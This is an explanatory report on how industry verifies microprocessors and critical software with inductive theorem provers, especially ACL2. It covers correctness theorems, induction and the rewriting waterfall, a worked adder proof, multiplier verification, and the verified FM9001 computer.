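# Formal verification of microprocessors and critical software with inductive theorem provers: what industrial deployments have shown

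## What is proved about a processor, and with which tools

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that hardware or software meets its specification, a mathematical statement of what it should do. People nearly always write these proofs with a theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks proofs, usually guided by a human who supplies intermediate results called lemmas. They need such a program because the specification of a computing system can fill hundreds of pages, while most propositions in mathematics fit on a few. Boyer and Moore (1990) observed in *A Theorem Prover for a Computational Logic* that proofs about such systems are also longer, more tedious and more prone to error. Boyer and Moore wrote the ancestor of ACL2, a prover that chip companies have used since the 1990s.

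### Levels of description

Engineers describe the same processor several times, in different languages and at very different lengths. Warren Hunt, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who also worked for the chip designer Centaur Technology, gave their rough sizes in *Industrial Use (of ACL2) for Hardware Verification* (2021).

| Level | What the description contains | Rough size |
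|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Registers, flags and memory, and the effect of each instruction on them | Hundreds of pages |
| Microcode | Small programs inside the processor that carry out its complex instructions | 50,000 entries of over 100 bits |
| Register-transfer level (RTL) | What each register holds after every clock cycle, usually in the language Verilog | Tens of thousands of pages |
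| Netlist | Individual gates and the wires between them | Millions of pages |

The instruction set is the processor as its programmers see it. A mathematical model of it consists of a type of states and a function that takes a state and returns the next. *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (Goel, Slobodova and colleagues, 2019) presents such a model for x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors. The model's function fetches bytes from memory, decodes them into an instruction, computes the results and writes them back into the state. Decoding alone is intricate because x86 instructions are 1 to 15 bytes long and the model distinguishes about 3,400 variants.

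The hardware generally does not execute these instructions directly, but translates each one into a sequence of simpler micro-operations. For an easy instruction, the sequence comes from a table. For a harder one, such as dividing a 128-bit number by a 64-bit one, the processor runs microcode, which can branch and loop. The RTL is text that engineers write, and software generates the circuits from it. Below the netlist are the transistors and their layout on the silicon. Circuit delays, power consumption and errors from stray energy need separate treatment, because a proof about what a circuit computes assumes that the circuit physically works as designed.

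### The form of a correctness theorem

A verification takes two of these descriptions, the lower one as implementation and the higher one as specification, and relates them by an equation. For a simple processor that completes one instruction per step, the equation is:

`project(step(s)) = isa-step(project(s))`

Here *s* is a state of the implementation, and *step* advances it. *Isa-step* executes one instruction as the instruction set specifies. *Project* maps an implementation state to an instruction-set state by dropping everything a programmer cannot see and reading the remaining bits as register contents, flags, a program counter and memory.

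Suppose that two registers hold 5 and 7 and that the next instruction adds the second to the first. One can run the circuit and then read its registers, or read the registers first and then apply the rule for addition. Either way, the first register must hold 12, the program counter must have advanced, and everything else must be as the rule for addition leaves it. The theorem covers every state *s*, and induction on the number of steps extends it to programs of any length. The next section explains how a prover carries out this induction.

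Faster processors begin an instruction before earlier ones have finished, so at most moments the state of the hardware corresponds to no state of the instruction set. Hunt's *The FM9001 Microprocessor Verification and Proving Very Large Theorems* presents a solution, worked out with Jun Sawada, that compares the two machines only when the hardware is empty, with no instruction in progress. If the hardware starts empty and runs for *n* clock cycles until it is empty again, its visible state must equal the one the instruction set gives after the *m* instructions completed in that time. External interrupts need a looser statement, since the hardware can take them at different points. The theorem then is that for each course the hardware may follow, the instruction set allows a course that executes and interrupts the same instructions. A proof that a more abstract system allows every behaviour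 of a concrete one is called a refinement proof.

Sawada proved such a theorem in ACL2 for the FM9801, a research design with up to 11 instructions in flight, on the assumption that programs do not modify their own code. Nearly all the labour went into invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that every step preserves. One invariant was that an instruction executed on a guess about a branch's direction never makes its result permanent. The proof of the invariants took 1,034 kilobytes of script, and the final theorem took another 37. Simulation had already removed most of the bugs from the design, but the proof exposed 12 others, all during the work on the invariants.

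For commercial processors the theorems are narrower. Goel and colleagues, who worked at Centaur, wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet completely verified an industrial design. Their own theorems concern a single instruction that starts from a legal state and runs without interference. They divide this claim into separate equations for the decoder, translation and microcode, and the execution units. Under the equation for the execution units, the circuit's outputs equal those of the specification for every micro-operation, input and configuration. The theorems do not cover memory access or the scheduling of micro-operations.

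All these theorems establish full functional correctness for the part they cover, meaning that it produces exactly the specified results in every case, provided the specification itself is right. Other proofs address a single safety or security property, such as the absence of deadlock in a circuit. The avionics company Rockwell Collins used ACL2 to prove properties of this sort about the AAMP7G, a processor for cryptographic devices. According to the ACL2 manual, the properties concern information flow in a chip whose hardware keeps partitions separate.

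Neither kind of theorem implies the other. A chip may keep its partitions apart and still add wrongly. Conversely, the Spectre attacks of 2018 work on processors that compute every result correctly. The processor executes some instructions on a guess and discards the results when the guess is wrong, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing memory accesses. An ordinary instruction-set specification does not describe timing, so the equation above still holds. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) addresses this gap with bit- and cycle-accurate models of an instruction set and a processor.

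For software, the choice between the two kinds depends largely on cost. *The HACMS program*, a 2017 account of a US defence research programme on software that attackers cannot exploit, described full functional correctness for all software as well beyond what was then possible. It recommended focusing on components that can protect the rest of a system, such as separation kernels, compilers and cryptographic algorithms.

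### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Hunt's standard example is a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. It has 128 input bits, so testing every input would require 2^128 additions, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion additions a second, that would take more than 10^22 years. A program that compares the circuit's equations with those of addition finishes in less than a second.

Test teams find most bugs by trying awkward values and a great many random ones, but this cannot rule out a bug that appears for only a tiny fraction of inputs. *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation* (Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, 2011) reports a bug in Centaur's floating-point adder that appeared, at the highest precision, for exactly one pair of numbers. The proof that covers all pairs ran in under an hour.

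Algebra makes this possible because it covers all values at once. Hunt's smallest example is a circuit that doubles a number by feeding it into both inputs of an adder. The specification is 2*i*, the implementation is *i* + *i*, and a few lines of school algebra show the two are equal for every *i*.

Verification teams can use four main techniques. Simulation runs the design on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It can handle a whole chip, but it checks only the inputs that were run. Equivalence checking takes two descriptions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the transistors, and decides automatically whether they can ever produce different outputs. Model checking takes an initial state, a transition function and a property, and searches automatically for a reachable state in which the property fails. It either returns a counterexample or reports that the property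 always holds, and some model checkers also supply an invariant that another program can check. Theorem proving works in a general logic, where a statement may concern numbers of any size or runs of any length, but a person has to find the lemmas.

Hunt calls the automatic methods "microprocessor algebra" and theorem proving "microprocessor calculus", and in 2021 he described commercial users as relying mainly on the algebra. Some also guide a theorem prover to verify invariants and to combine results from the automatic tools into one larger theorem. The automatic tools tend to run out of memory or time on large problems, so someone must split these problems into parts, and a theorem prover can check that the parts together cover the whole problem.

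### Nqthm and ACL2

Boyer and Moore began their prover in Edinburgh in 1971, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)*. Its logic was a small dialect of Lisp. *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* (2013) credits the prover with the breakthrough in finding proofs by induction automatically. The first version took no guidance from its user, and Boyer and Moore recalled that it could prove little harder than the associativity of multiplication or the correctness of a simple sorting program.

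This changed when the program gained a facility for lemmas. The user proposes an intermediate theorem, and the program proves it and can then apply it in later proofs. With enough well-chosen lemmas, users got the prover, by then named Nqthm, to prove Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Its developers came to regard it as closer to a proof checker than a theorem prover, because they almost always had to suggest the main steps themselves. They also warned that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to use well without substantial study.

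In 1987 a company called Computational Logic, Inc. opened in Austin to bring this technology to industry. Its researchers used Nqthm to verify a small computer from the gates up to its programs. Definitions in Nqthm were also programs, so one could run a model of a processor as well as prove things about it, but Nqthm's home-made Lisp was too slow for projects of that size. In 1989 Boyer and Moore started again with a side-effect-free subset of Common Lisp, an industrial standard with good compilers. The result was ACL2, "A Computational Logic for Applicative Common Lisp". Boyer later left the project, and Matt Kaufmann joined Moore as its co-author. Moore and Heule, in *Industrial Use of ACL2*, date its first industrial use to 1993.

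Speed mattered because verifiers needed to test their models on many inputs. A theorem is proved about a model, so if the model misrepresents the chip, the proof doesn't show that the chip is correct. Engineers can't easily check a formula on paper for such errors, but they can run an executable model on the same inputs as the company's own simulator, a practice known as co-simulation. Before proving anything about the floating-point arithmetic of AMD's Athlon processor, the verifiers ran 100 million test cases through both the ACL2 model and AMD's RTL simulator and compared the answers. *Industrial Hardware and Software Verification with ACL2* (Hunt, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team at Centaur checked its translated Verilog against two commercial simulators with millions of tests.

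This check is also testing and can miss errors, but a mistake in translating a design language is likely to spoil many results, so a large sample has a good chance of exposing it. The proof covers errors that appear only for rare operand pairs. The model can also be useful apart from the proof. Motorola's ran several times faster than the company's existing engineering model, and Hunt gives speeds of 300,000 to 3.3 million instructions per second for the Texas group's x86 model. Even so, the complaint Moore and Heule heard most often from industrial users was that ACL2 runs too slowly, and they rarely heard complaints about the limits of its logic.

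### Other provers, and who uses ACL2

Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean also support proof by induction, and their logics are more expressive than ACL2's. They leave more of the proof to the user, who typically specifies the induction and directs the remaining steps with commands, though all four have some automation. Hardware proofs with provers of this kind go back to the 1980s. Windley (1995), in *Formal modeling and verification of microprocessors*, used the HOL prover and called every processor verification up to then "a virtuoso performance". *CircuitProver* (2026) still lists finding invariants and lemmas among the tasks that take substantial human effort, in ACL2 as well as in HOL and Rocq.

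ACL2's executable logic is no longer unusual. Lean 4 is both a programming language and a prover, and *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates RTL into executable Lean models.

The current release of ACL2 is version 8.7, which Kaufmann and Moore dated March 20, 2026. It is free and comes with a library of user-contributed definitions and theorems, which held about 123,000 theorems in 2016. Computational Logic closed in the late 1990s, and its staff took the prover to former clients, including AMD, Motorola, IBM and Rockwell Collins. *Industrial hardware and software verification with ACL2* (Hunt, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2017) lists those four as regular users, along with Centaur, Intel, Oracle and the Kestrel Institute, a research organisation. Moore and Heule add Arm, which uses ACL2 for floating-point designs.

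There is less evidence for the years since. Sol Swords and Anna Slobodova, who built Centaur's verification tools, took their expertise to Intel and Arm. Swords was at Intel when he co-edited the proceedings of the 2023 ACL2 workshop (Coglio and Swords, 2023), and the programme of the 2025 workshop at the University of Texas at Austin lists Slobodova, of Arm, as an invited speaker. Their moves do not establish which designs, if any, either company now verifies with ACL2.

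## How simplification and induction produce a proof

Induction extends the one-step equation for a processor to runs of any length. Whenever a user defines a recursive function in ACL2, the proof that it terminates also justifies an induction scheme.

### Why a definition must terminate

A recursive function calls itself, usually on a smaller input. Each definition adds to the logic an axiom that the function applied to its inputs equals the body of the definition. Some such axioms are contradictory. Manolios's *Refinement and Theorem Proving* gives the example bad(x) = not bad(x). With this axiom, anyone could prove any statement, including that a faulty chip is correct.

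ACL2 therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function terminates. The proof needs a measure, an expression whose value gets smaller at each recursive call and cannot get smaller forever. The length of the first list is a suitable measure for a function that joins two lists by working through the first. Most measures are natural numbers, but ACL2 also allows ordinals, an extension of the natural numbers in which every decreasing sequence still ends. Ordinals can rank pairs of natural numbers in dictionary order, so a drop in the first number counts as a decrease however much the second grows.

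ACL2 can guess the measure for common kinds of recursion, and the user supplies the others. In an example from the ACL2 manual, a function counts an index *i* down and stops when *i* + 1 reaches 0. The measure *i* + 1 is positive at every recursive call, but ACL2 rejects it because a measure must be an ordinal for every possible input, and for *i* = −7 it is −6. A measure that treats such values as 0 solves the problem.

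### From recursion to induction

Kaufmann and Moore, in *Industrial Proofs with ACL2*, use a function that adds up the numbers from *n* down to 0:

```
sum(0) = 0
sum(n) = n + sum(n − 1)    for n > 0
```

The theorem is that sum(*n*) = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every natural number *n*. The definition has one case without a recursive call and one case with it, and the induction has the same two cases. The base case is *n* = 0, where both sides are 0. In the induction step *n* is positive, and the induction hypothesis is that the formula holds for *n* − 1, the input of the recursive call. Expanding the definition turns sum(*n*) into *n* + sum(*n* − 1), the hypothesis turns that into *n* + (*n* − 1)*n*/2, and algebra simplifies the result to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. ACL2 does this automatically once the user has loaded the standard arithmetic library.

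The termination proof justifies the induction. If the formula failed for some inputs, at least one of them would have the smallest measure. That input could not be a base case, because the base cases have been proved. Its recursive call would have a smaller measure, so the formula would hold there, and by the induction step it would also hold for the original input, which is a contradiction. The formula therefore holds for every input. The same argument works for any function whose measure decreases with each recursive call, whether its inputs are numbers, lists or processor states.

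*The Mechanical Theorem Prover* (Kaufmann, 2000) describes how ACL2 picks an induction scheme. For each recursive function in the conjecture, ACL2 forms a scheme with the same cases as the function's definition and one induction hypothesis per recursive call. It then compares these schemes, merges some of them if they fit together, and selects one. Only the arguments in the measure have to shrink. An induction hypothesis may use any values for the other arguments, and the adder proof below depends on this.

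### The order of the proof steps

Before trying induction, ACL2 passes each goal through a fixed sequence of procedures that users call the waterfall. If a procedure applies, it either proves the goal or replaces it with new goals, which start again at the top. ACL2's *HINTS-AND-THE-WATERFALL* gives the order: simplification, destructor elimination, use of equalities, generalisation, and elimination of irrelevant facts. When none of these applies, ACL2 sets the goal aside for induction. The base cases and induction steps then go through the same sequence. Imandra, a more recent prover, also has a waterfall with destructor elimination and use of equalities.

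Manolios remarks that most of the interesting work in an inductive proof happens in the simplifier, even though people consider induction the system's strength. The simplifier expands definitions, evaluates constant expressions such as 2^32, splits formulas into cases, and uses a decision procedure for linear inequalities. Above all, it applies rewrite rules, which are proved equations used from left to right to replace one expression with another. Many rules are conditional, so the simplifier must establish their hypotheses before applying them.

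Kaufmann's textbook shows every stage of one proof. The function *rev* reverses a list by reversing everything after the first element and then putting the first element at the end. The theorem is that reversing a list twice gives back the original. In the induction step, the list *a* is not empty, and the hypothesis is that the theorem holds for *a* without its first element. The table shows how the goal changes. In it, *app* joins two lists, [u] is the list containing only *u*, and cons(u, w) is the list *w* with *u* added at the front.

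| Procedure | What it does here | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | rev(rev(a)) = a |
| Simplification | Expands the definition of rev(a) | rev(app(rev(rest a), [first a])) = a |
| Destructor elimination | Writes *a* as cons(a1, a2), so that "first" and "rest" disappear | rev(app(rev(a2), [a1])) = cons(a1, a2) |
| Use of equalities | Uses the hypothesis rev(rev(a2)) = a2 on the right-hand side and discards it | rev(app(rev(a2), [a1])) = cons(a1, rev(rev(a2))) |
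| Generalisation | Replaces rev(a2) by a new variable *r* | rev(app(r, [a1])) = cons(a1, rev(r)) |
| Elimination of irrelevance | Drops the remaining hypothesis, which concerns only a2 | (unchanged) |

The last goal is to show that adding an element to the end of a list and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing the list first and then adding the element to the front, a fact that is useful in its own right. ACL2 proves it by a second induction, on *r*, and simplification alone proves both cases. Kaufmann knows of no proof of the original theorem that avoids a comparable lemma. Here ACL2 found the lemma without help, and the whole proof took 0.13 seconds on a computer of the time.

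The procedures after simplification are partly guesswork. Each guarantees that if the new goal is a theorem, so is the old one, but discarding a hypothesis or replacing an expression with a variable can turn a true goal into a false one, which ACL2 will then try in vain to prove. The prover is still sound, since it never reports success on a false conjecture, but a conjecture may be true even if ACL2 fails to prove it.

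### Failed proofs and the lemmas that repair them

Most first attempts at a substantial theorem fail. Kaufmann and Moore (2023) write in *Advances in ACL2 Proof Debugging Tools* that users generally experience many failed proofs. Once an attempt starts, the user can only interrupt it, so they must supply any guidance beforehand, as hints or lemmas.

ACL2's *How the theorem prover works* recommends a routine called "The Method". The user submits a conjecture, the attempt fails, and ACL2 prints a few formulas called key checkpoints. The user reads these, thinks of a fact that would help, and gets ACL2 to prove it as a lemma, using the same routine if necessary. Then the user resubmits the original conjecture. According to ACL2's *What questions to ask at key checkpoints*, the prover prints only checkpoints from before any induction and from under the outermost one, and beginners should start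 with a simple-looking one from the first group. ACL2's *THE METHOD* acknowledges that no recipe, applied by rote, will produce difficult proofs.

A lemma helps because ACL2 stores it as a rule, usually a rewrite rule, which works in one direction. The ACL2 manual gives the example of a lemma that an element belongs to the reverse of a list exactly when it belongs to the list. A rule that rewrites member(a, rev(b)) to member(a, b) removes *rev* from later goals. The opposite rule turns member(a, b) into member(a, rev(b)), then into member(a, rev(rev(b))), until the computer runs out of some resource. Rules that are harmless separately can also loop together. In a proof about the leaves of trees in Kaufmann's textbook, a new rewrite rule and the definition of a function repeatedly reversed each other's changes until Lisp's stack overflowed. ACL2 requires a termination proof for definitions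 but not for rewrite rules, because a loop in the rewriter wastes time but cannot prove anything false.

The best lemma is often more general than the case at hand. Manolios gives the conjecture that joining a list *x* to itself and then to *x* again gives the same result whichever join comes first:

```
app(app(x, x), x) = app(x, app(x, x))
```

ACL2 doesn't prove this unaided. Induction on *x* shortens all three copies in the hypothesis, but expanding the definition shortens only the copy that *app* recurs on, so the hypothesis doesn't match the expanded goal. ACL2 automatically proves the version with three different lists *x*, *y* and *z*, because induction then needs to shorten only *x*. Once that theorem is in the database, the special case follows immediately.

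ACL2's developers acknowledge that the Method has limits. The user follows ACL2's proof strategy and fills in the gaps, but for some theorems that strategy is wrong. The usual sign is a series of checkpoints that seem unrelated to why the theorem is true. The user then has to work out the proof independently and submit its main lemmas in order.

Lemmas from one proof can be reused in later ones. According to Kaufmann and Moore, the 1995 proof that floating-point division on AMD's K5 processor met the standard for such arithmetic took about 1,200 lemmas. These became the basis of a library, and the effort behind AMD's later proofs is harder to measure because they drew on it. In ACL2, a file of definitions and theorems is called a book. After ACL2 has certified a book, other projects can load it without running its proofs again. Davis and Kaufmann (2014) write in *Industrial-Strength Documentation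 for ACL2* that an industrial project may add hundreds of thousands of lines of its own to the shared libraries.

### A worked example: an adder of any width

A ripple-carry adder adds two binary numbers the way people add decimal numbers by hand, starting at the lowest digit and carrying into the next. In the following model, a number is a list of bits with the lowest bit first, and the function *v* gives its value. The notation (x, a') means a list with first bit *x* and remaining bits *a'*.

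```
v(empty)   = 0
v((x, a')) = x + 2·v(a')
```

At each position, a circuit called a full adder takes three bits *x*, *y* and *z*, where *z* is the incoming carry. It outputs a sum bit *s*, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and a new carry *c'*, which is 1 if at least two of them are. Both outputs depend only on how many inputs are 1, so four cases cover all possible inputs.

| Inputs equal to 1 | s | c' | s + 2c' |
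|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first and last columns agree, which proves the full-adder identity: *s* + 2*c'* = *x* + *y* + *z*. The complete adder applies a full adder to the first bits and calls itself on the rest with the new carry:

```
adder(c, empty, empty)     = (c)
adder(c, (x, a'), (y, b')) = (s, adder(c', a', b'))
    where s and c' are the full adder's outputs for x, y and c
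```

The length of *a* decreases at every call, so the definition terminates. The theorem is that for any carry bit *c* and any bit lists *a* and *b* of equal length,

```
v(adder(c, a, b)) = c + v(a) + v(b)
```

The recursion supplies the scheme. In the base case both lists are empty, the output is the single bit *c*, and its value is *c* + 2·0 = *c*, as the theorem requires. In the induction step *a* is (x, a') and *b* is (y, b'). The hypothesis has the arguments of the recursive call, which are *c'*, *a'* and *b'*:

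```
v(adder(c', a', b')) = c' + v(a') + v(b')
```

One may use it only if its own conditions hold. They do, because removing one bit from each of two equally long lists leaves equally long lists, and *c'* is a bit. The step is then a short calculation:

```
v(adder(c, a, b))
  = s + 2·v(adder(c', a', b'))         definitions of adder and v
  = s + 2·(c' + v(a') + v(b'))         induction hypothesis
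  = (s + 2c') + 2·v(a') + 2·v(b')      algebra
  = (x + y + c) + 2·v(a') + 2·v(b')    full-adder identity
  = c + v(a) + v(b)                    definition of v
```

The induction hypothesis must use the new carry, because the second line of the calculation contains adder(c', a', b'). A hypothesis with the old carry would describe adder(c, a', b'), and the two can differ. When *x* = *y* = 1 and *c* = 0, the new carry is 1. The induction scheme can change the carry because its measure is the length of *a*. The theorem also has to cover both carries. Trying to prove only the case with no initial carry, v(adder(0, a, b)) = v(a) + v(b), would give a hypothesis about carry 0, but when *x* = *y* = 1 the step needs one about carry 1.

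To check the theorem on 3 + 1, we write 3 as (1, 1) and 1 as (1, 0), with an initial carry of 0. The first full adder receives 1, 1 and 0, and outputs sum 0 and carry 1. The second receives 1, 0 and 1, and again outputs sum 0 and carry 1. The lists are now empty, so the last carry becomes the top bit. The result is (0, 0, 1), whose value is 0 + 2·0 + 4·1 = 4.

Kaufmann's textbook has an adder that also accepts lists of different lengths, and its proof shows The Method at work. ACL2 first rejected the definition because it had chosen a measure based only on the first list, and the second may be longer. ACL2 accepted the definition with the combined length as the measure, but the proof of the correctness theorem failed. The first useful checkpoint appeared some 1,300 lines into the output. This checkpoint and the later ones concerned the case in which one number has no bits left, and they led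 to two lemmas: adding an empty number with carry 0 leaves the value unchanged, and adding one with carry 1 raises the value by 1. The user has to submit them in that order because the proof of the second depends on the first. With both lemmas, ACL2 proved the theorem.

To turn such a definition into hardware, a designer picks a width and expands the recursion that many times. For 64 bits, the result is a chain of 64 full adders. The inductive theorem holds for every width, whereas Hunt's automatic comparison covers one width at a time. But the theorem applies only to this design, and a faster adder that computes its carries in parallel needs another proof.

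ACL2 doesn't always find the right scheme. Another example in the textbook is a compiler that translates arithmetic expressions into code for a stack machine. To compute *x* · *y*, the compiled code leaves the value of *x* on the stack, computes *y* above it and multiplies the two. The hypothesis about *y* must therefore concern a stack that already holds the value of *x*, just as the adder's hypothesis concerns the new carry. But ACL2 took its scheme from the function that evaluates expressions, which has no stack, so both hypotheses had the original stack and the proof failed. The remedy was to define an otherwise useless function whose second recursive call adds the value of *x* to the stack, and to add a hint to use that function's scheme.

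### Where industrial proofs need induction

Loops are the most obvious place. Manolios has a ten-instruction program for a simple processor that multiplies *x* by *y* through repeated addition. Register 1 starts at *x*, register 2 holds *y*, and register 3 starts at 0. Each pass subtracts 1 from register 1 and adds register 2 to register 3, until register 1 is 0. For *x* = 3 and *y* = 4 the program leaves the loop after 19 instructions with 12 in register 3. A proof for every natural number *x* can use the invariant

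```
register 3 + register 1 × register 2 = x·y
```

This holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because register 3 increases by exactly the amount the product decreases. At the end register 1 is 0, so register 3 holds *x*·*y*. The induction is on the number of passes remaining and is routine, but finding the right statement to prove can be very hard. Kaufmann and Moore report that, for one program on a Motorola signal processor, the author needed many days to work out a suitable generalisation.

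Proofs about hardware use induction over clock cycles to show that an invariant always holds. Here too the induction takes one line, and the effort goes into showing that a single cycle preserves the invariant. The proofs about operating-system kernels later in the report use the same method, with system calls and interrupts in place of clock cycles.

Induction can also relate the cycles of a pipelined processor to the instructions of its specification without waiting for the pipeline to empty. Manolios runs two additions on a three-stage machine whose registers *ra* and *rb* both start at 1. The first puts *ra* + *ra* in *rb*, and the second puts *rb* + *ra* in *ra*. The instruction set needs two steps. The hardware needs five clock cycles, since each instruction passes through three stages and the second has to wait a cycle for the new value of *rb*. The program counters disagree as well,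 because the hardware's counter points to the next instruction to fetch. Manolios maps each hardware state to an instruction-set state whose counter points to the next instruction to complete. The hardware's six states then look like this:

| Clock cycle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next instruction to complete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ra, rb | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |

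Without the repetitions, this is the sequence of states in the specification. A proof for all programs has to show that each clock cycle either completes one step of the specification or leaves the visible state unchanged and decreases a measure. Without the measure, a machine that stalls forever would satisfy the theorem. Because the measure cannot decrease forever, the hardware can repeat a state only finitely many times in a row, so it cannot deadlock if the specification cannot.

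Some systems have no fixed size. Kaufmann and Moore mention a simple Java class that starts an unbounded number of threads, all of which update a shared counter. The theorem is that the counter's value only goes up. Its proof produced about 19,000 subgoals and took 84 megabytes to print.

### Bit-blasting and clause processors

Much hardware has a fixed width, and verifying it usually does not require induction. Verifiers can instead use bit-blasting, which turns each 32-bit input into 32 Boolean variables and each operation into Boolean formulas. A program then decides whether the implementation and the specification can ever differ. Some programs do this by building binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which test the input bits in a fixed order and merge all branches that continue identically, so equal functions have equal diagrams. Others, called SAT solvers, search for an assignment of bits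 that makes the two outputs differ.

*Centaur Verification Approach* (Davis, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a well-known C routine that counts the ones in a 32-bit word using shifts, masks and a multiplication. Its constants, such as 0x55555555, make it hard to see why the routine works. ACL2 took 0.09 seconds to prove the routine equal to the plain definition of the count, with no lemmas from the user.

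The waterfall does not include bit-blasting, but users can add their own procedures by writing a clause processor, a function that takes a goal, in a form that logicians call a clause, and returns a list of new goals. Proving the new goals must be enough to prove the old one. As in the waterfall, an empty list means that the processor has proved the goal. A user may install a processor without proving that it meets this condition, but ACL2 then requires an explicit mark called a trust tag. If the user proves the condition in ACL2, the processor becomes as trustworthy as the rest of the prover. Centaur's bit-blaster, which proved the C routine, is a verified clause processor.

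Proofs of this condition are themselves inductive, because a clause processor handles formulas as data, in the form of nested lists of symbols, and formulas have no maximum size. To verify a simple processor that deletes repeated hypotheses from a goal, for example, one defines a function that computes whether a formula is true for given values of its variables, and then proves, by induction on the list of hypotheses, that the shortened list is true exactly when the original is. More ambitious proofs have the same structure. Davis (2007) used ACL2 to prove the soundness of an entire rewriter, including conditional rules and caching, for a new prover called Milawa. Kaufmann and Moore list a verified BDD package that ran at about 60% of the speed of a standard unverified one, and a verified checker for proofs from another prover, Ivy. Such a checker rejects faulty proofs, so the program that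 finds the proofs does not need to be verified.

### Why multipliers are different

Plain bit-blasting works well for adders but badly for multipliers. In an addition, once a BDD has tested the lowest few bits of both numbers, those bits affect the higher positions only through a single carry bit. In a multiplication, every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, so the diagram must distinguish an enormous number of cases. Temel, Slobodova and Hunt (2020), in *Automated and Scalable Verification of Integer Multipliers*, explain that these diagrams need exponentially growing memory, which limits them to small circuits, and that SAT-based methods have not scaled either.

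Multiplier designs add to the difficulty. A 64-by-64-bit multiplier that uses the simplest method forms 4,096 single-bit products and then adds them. Fast designs add the products with an irregular tree of full adders working in parallel, and many use a more complicated encoding to reduce the number of products. Comparing such a circuit with a simpler reference multiplier works only if the two have a similar structure. Centaur's verifiers instead split their multiplier proofs into pieces small enough for their bit-level tools, but a person has to decide where to split them.

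Temel and colleagues return to rewriting, using the same arithmetic as the adder proof. For any integer *n*, let s(n) be the remainder when *n* is divided by 2, and let c(n) be half of *n*, rounded down. Then s(n) + 2c(n) = *n*, which is the full-adder identity extended to all integers. A full adder with inputs *x*, *y* and *z* outputs s(x + y + z) and c(x + y + z). After ACL2 proves this for each adder in the design, it can describe the whole circuit with *s*, *c* and addition, without analyzing the gates inside the adders again.

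What remains is to untangle the tree. The fourth output bit of a small multiplier starts out as the first of these expressions and ends up as the second:

```
s( s( s(p) + t + c(q) ) + c( s(q) + c(r) ) )
s( p + t + c( q + c(r) ) )
```

Here *p* + *t* is the sum of the single-bit products in that bit's own column, and *q* and *r* are the sums for the next two columns to the right. The simplification uses two facts. An *s* inside another *s* is redundant, since s(s(x) + y) = s(x + y). Two carries combine into one, since c(q) + c(s(q) + k) = c(q + k), which follows from the identity. The final expression is long multiplication as taught in school, which adds up the column, adds the carry from the column to its right, and keeps the last bit. ACL2 rewrites the specification into the same form and checks that the two expressions are identical.

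The method verified 64-by-64-bit multipliers of many designs in one to three seconds each. On a 2014 desktop computer, it verified eight kinds of 1,024-by-1,024-bit multiplier in less than ten minutes each, while the best competing tools needed more than three hours. Temel and colleagues proved in ACL2 that the method is sound, but not that it succeeds on every correct multiplier. The method also requires the design's adders to still be separate modules, because the rules that simplify adders conflict with the rules for the rest of the circuit, and ACL2 has to apply the two sets at different stages.

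## Motorola's signal processor and the verified computer before it

Before any chip company hired it, Computational Logic, Inc. used Nqthm to verify a small computer of its own design. That would not have been feasible ten years earlier. Boyer and Moore recall in *Mechanized Formal Reasoning about Programs and Computing Machines* that in the late 1970s they needed thirty pages to describe the instruction set of a Bendix computer. The prover had trouble even processing the definition, and they expected great difficulty proving anything about it.

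### A computer verified in layers

*Special Issue on System Verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) described a system with four verified parts. Hunt designed a 32-bit processor, the FM8502, down to its gates. Moore wrote an assembler, linker and loader for an assembly language called Piton. Bill Young wrote a compiler to Piton from a small Pascal-like language, and Bevier wrote a simple operating-system kernel.

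The proofs connect because neighbouring theorems use the same definitions. Young's theorem relates the high-level language to Piton, Moore's relates Piton to the processor's instruction set, and Hunt's relates that instruction set to the gates. Together they imply that a compiled program runs on the gates according to the high-level language's definition. If Young and Moore had used slightly different definitions of Piton, both could have proved their theorems and the compiled program could still have run incorrectly. The kernel is a partial exception because it was written for a machine similar to the FM8502.

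Nobody could manufacture the FM8502, partly because some gates in its design had to drive more inputs than real gates can. Its successor, the FM9001, fixed this. Brock, Hunt and Kaufmann (1994) explain in *The FM9001 Microprocessor Proof* that Hunt had earlier written circuits as functions in the logic. For the FM9001, he and Bishop Brock instead treated the netlist as data, as commercial design software does. One Nqthm function simulated a netlist and another checked that it was well formed. Whenever chip manufacturer LSI Logic's software rejected one of their circuits, they tightened the check to reject that kind of circuit too.

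By the main theorem, for any state that a programmer can see and any number *n* of instructions, simulating the netlist for some number of clock cycles gives the same registers, flags and memory as executing the *n* instructions. The theorem assumes that no outside signal activates the chip's hold, reset or test inputs during those cycles. Further proofs showed that a suitable sequence of inputs resets the chip to a state from which the theorem applies. The full statement, with all its definitions, would take almost 200 pages to print, and the proof had at least six million steps.

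LSI Logic received the design at the end of July 1991 and delivered chips about six weeks later. Moore then adapted his assembler to the new processor and repeated the assembler's proof almost entirely automatically. Another member of the group, Matt Wilding, wrote and verified several Piton programs, including one that plays Nim. Wilding wrote in 1993 that nobody had tested the chip, the Piton compiler or the Nim program in a conventional way, and that each had worked the first time.

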